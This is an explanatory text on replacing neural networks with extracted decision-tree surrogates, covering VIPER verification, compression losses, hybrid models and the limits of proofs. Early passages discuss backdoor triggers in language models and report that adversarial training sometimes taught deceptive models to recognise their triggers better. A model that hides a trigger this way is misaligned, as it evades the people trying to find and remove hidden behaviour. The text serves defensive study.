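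Detectors rarely worked in a new field without considerable changes. Methods for images, for example, often failed on text. Large language models were the hardest case, because the number of possible prompts is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues, who spent years developing traditional detection methods, call them "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models. This criticism applies at least as strongly to extracted trees, which nobody has been able to fit to a whole language model.

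Finding a trigger does not remove it either. TrojAI focused more on repairing models in its final year, since discarding an expensive one is often impractical. The repairs reduced the danger, but Reese and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to remove triggers completely without harming normal performance. They also describe an experiment in which adversarial training, meant to remove bad behavior from deceptive language models, sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

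### Running the surrogate instead

Replacing the loan network with the three-leaf tree disables the hidden pattern even if nobody finds it. A tree also has an advantage over a distilled student network because a computer can often prove properties of the tree.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed this idea for control tasks in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their method, VIPER, extracts a tree from a network that has learned to play a game or keep a device balanced. It runs the current tree, records the situations that arise and the action the network would have taken in each, and fits a new tree to all the data collected so far. Including situations from the tree's own runs matters because a tree that makes small mistakes soon gets into situations that the network would never have reached.

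VIPER also weights each situation by how much harm a wrong action would do, as estimated by the network. Suppose a situation arises once in 10,000 steps, but a mistake there does 1,000 times the usual harm. It then makes up about 9% of the weighted data, so training favors a tree that handles it correctly. Methods that rank branches by support would discard its branch. Harm is a better guide than frequency to which rare behavior deserves a branch, but the network's estimates of harm may be wrong in rare situations.

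Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Such proofs are feasible because a tree divides the possible situations into a modest number of regions, each with a fixed action. The trees performed as well as the original networks, but the tasks were small and described by a few numbers. Replacing a network can reduce accuracy much more on other tasks, as in Eshbaugh's insurance example.

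Average performance can also hide the loss of useful rare behavior. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed large numbers of weights from image classifiers and found that overall accuracy hardly changed. The errors that compression added were concentrated on a small set of images, many of them unusual or from poorly represented parts of the data. Their compressed models were still neural networks, but a short tree is a far more drastic compression, so it is likely to have the same problem.

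Suppose the loan network's rare pattern was a fraud check that refused applications matching 20 details of a known scheme. Replacing the network with "approve if x1 and x2" would remove the check and change the answer for only 256 possible applications. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the change, but fraudsters who know the scheme would submit exactly those applications. The extraction method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a safeguard, since both are rare exceptions to a common rule.

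One precaution is to run both the network and the surrogate tree for a while and have a person examine every case in which they disagree. If the tree is faithful, there should be few. Each disagreement is either a fault in the network that the tree removes or a useful exception that the tree should keep, and it also serves as a counterexample for rebuilding the tree. The trial can only reveal exceptions that come up while it lasts, so a safeguard against a very rare event could still disappear unnoticed.

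Hybrid models replace only part of the network. The survey of combinatorial optimization describes systems in which a rule list decides the cases it covers and passes the rest to a black box. Some of these learn the rules first and then train the black box on the remaining cases. Designers can choose the share of inputs that the rules handle, called transparency. If a rule refused every loan application with x1 = no and the network decided the others, transparency would be 50% on uniform inputs. Of the 768 odd approvals, 512 would disappear and 256 would remain. The design blocks a trigger only where the rules apply, but auditors can then focus on the cases that still reach the network.

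### Why a proof about the tree does not protect the network

A bank might extract a tree, prove that it never approves an application with x1 = no, and keep using the network. The proof would be correct, but the network would still approve 512 such applications. A high fidelity score transfers the proof only in a statistical sense. If the tree never breaks a rule, then the network breaks it at most as often as the two disagree:

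P(network breaks the rule) ≤ P(network and tree disagree).

Both probabilities refer to the distribution used to measure fidelity. After 10,000 queries without a disagreement, the bank could claim with 95% confidence that the network breaks the rule for at most 0.03% of such applications. This bound may be good enough for accidental errors, but it offers little protection against someone who knows the trigger and can submit it at will.

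To transfer the proof completely, the bank needs a bound on the difference that holds for every input in the region concerned. The LinearizeNN problems have this form. If f is the network's output and g the surrogate's, and a solver has proved that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ u throughout a region, then

g(x) ≤ c − u for every x in the region implies f(x) ≤ c for every x in the region.

The surrogate has to meet a slightly stricter limit, with enough margin to cover how far the network may deviate from it. This can be worthwhile when an engineer wants to prove many properties of a controller, because the computationally demanding comparison with the network has to succeed only once, and all the later proofs can use the simple surrogate.

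To check a single rule, the bank does not need the surrogate. It can use the solver to check directly whether the network ever approves an application with x1 = no. This is no harder than proving that the network and the tree agree on all such applications, since the tree refuses every one. For the two-unit network, the answer is yes, and the solver returns an application that contains the trigger.
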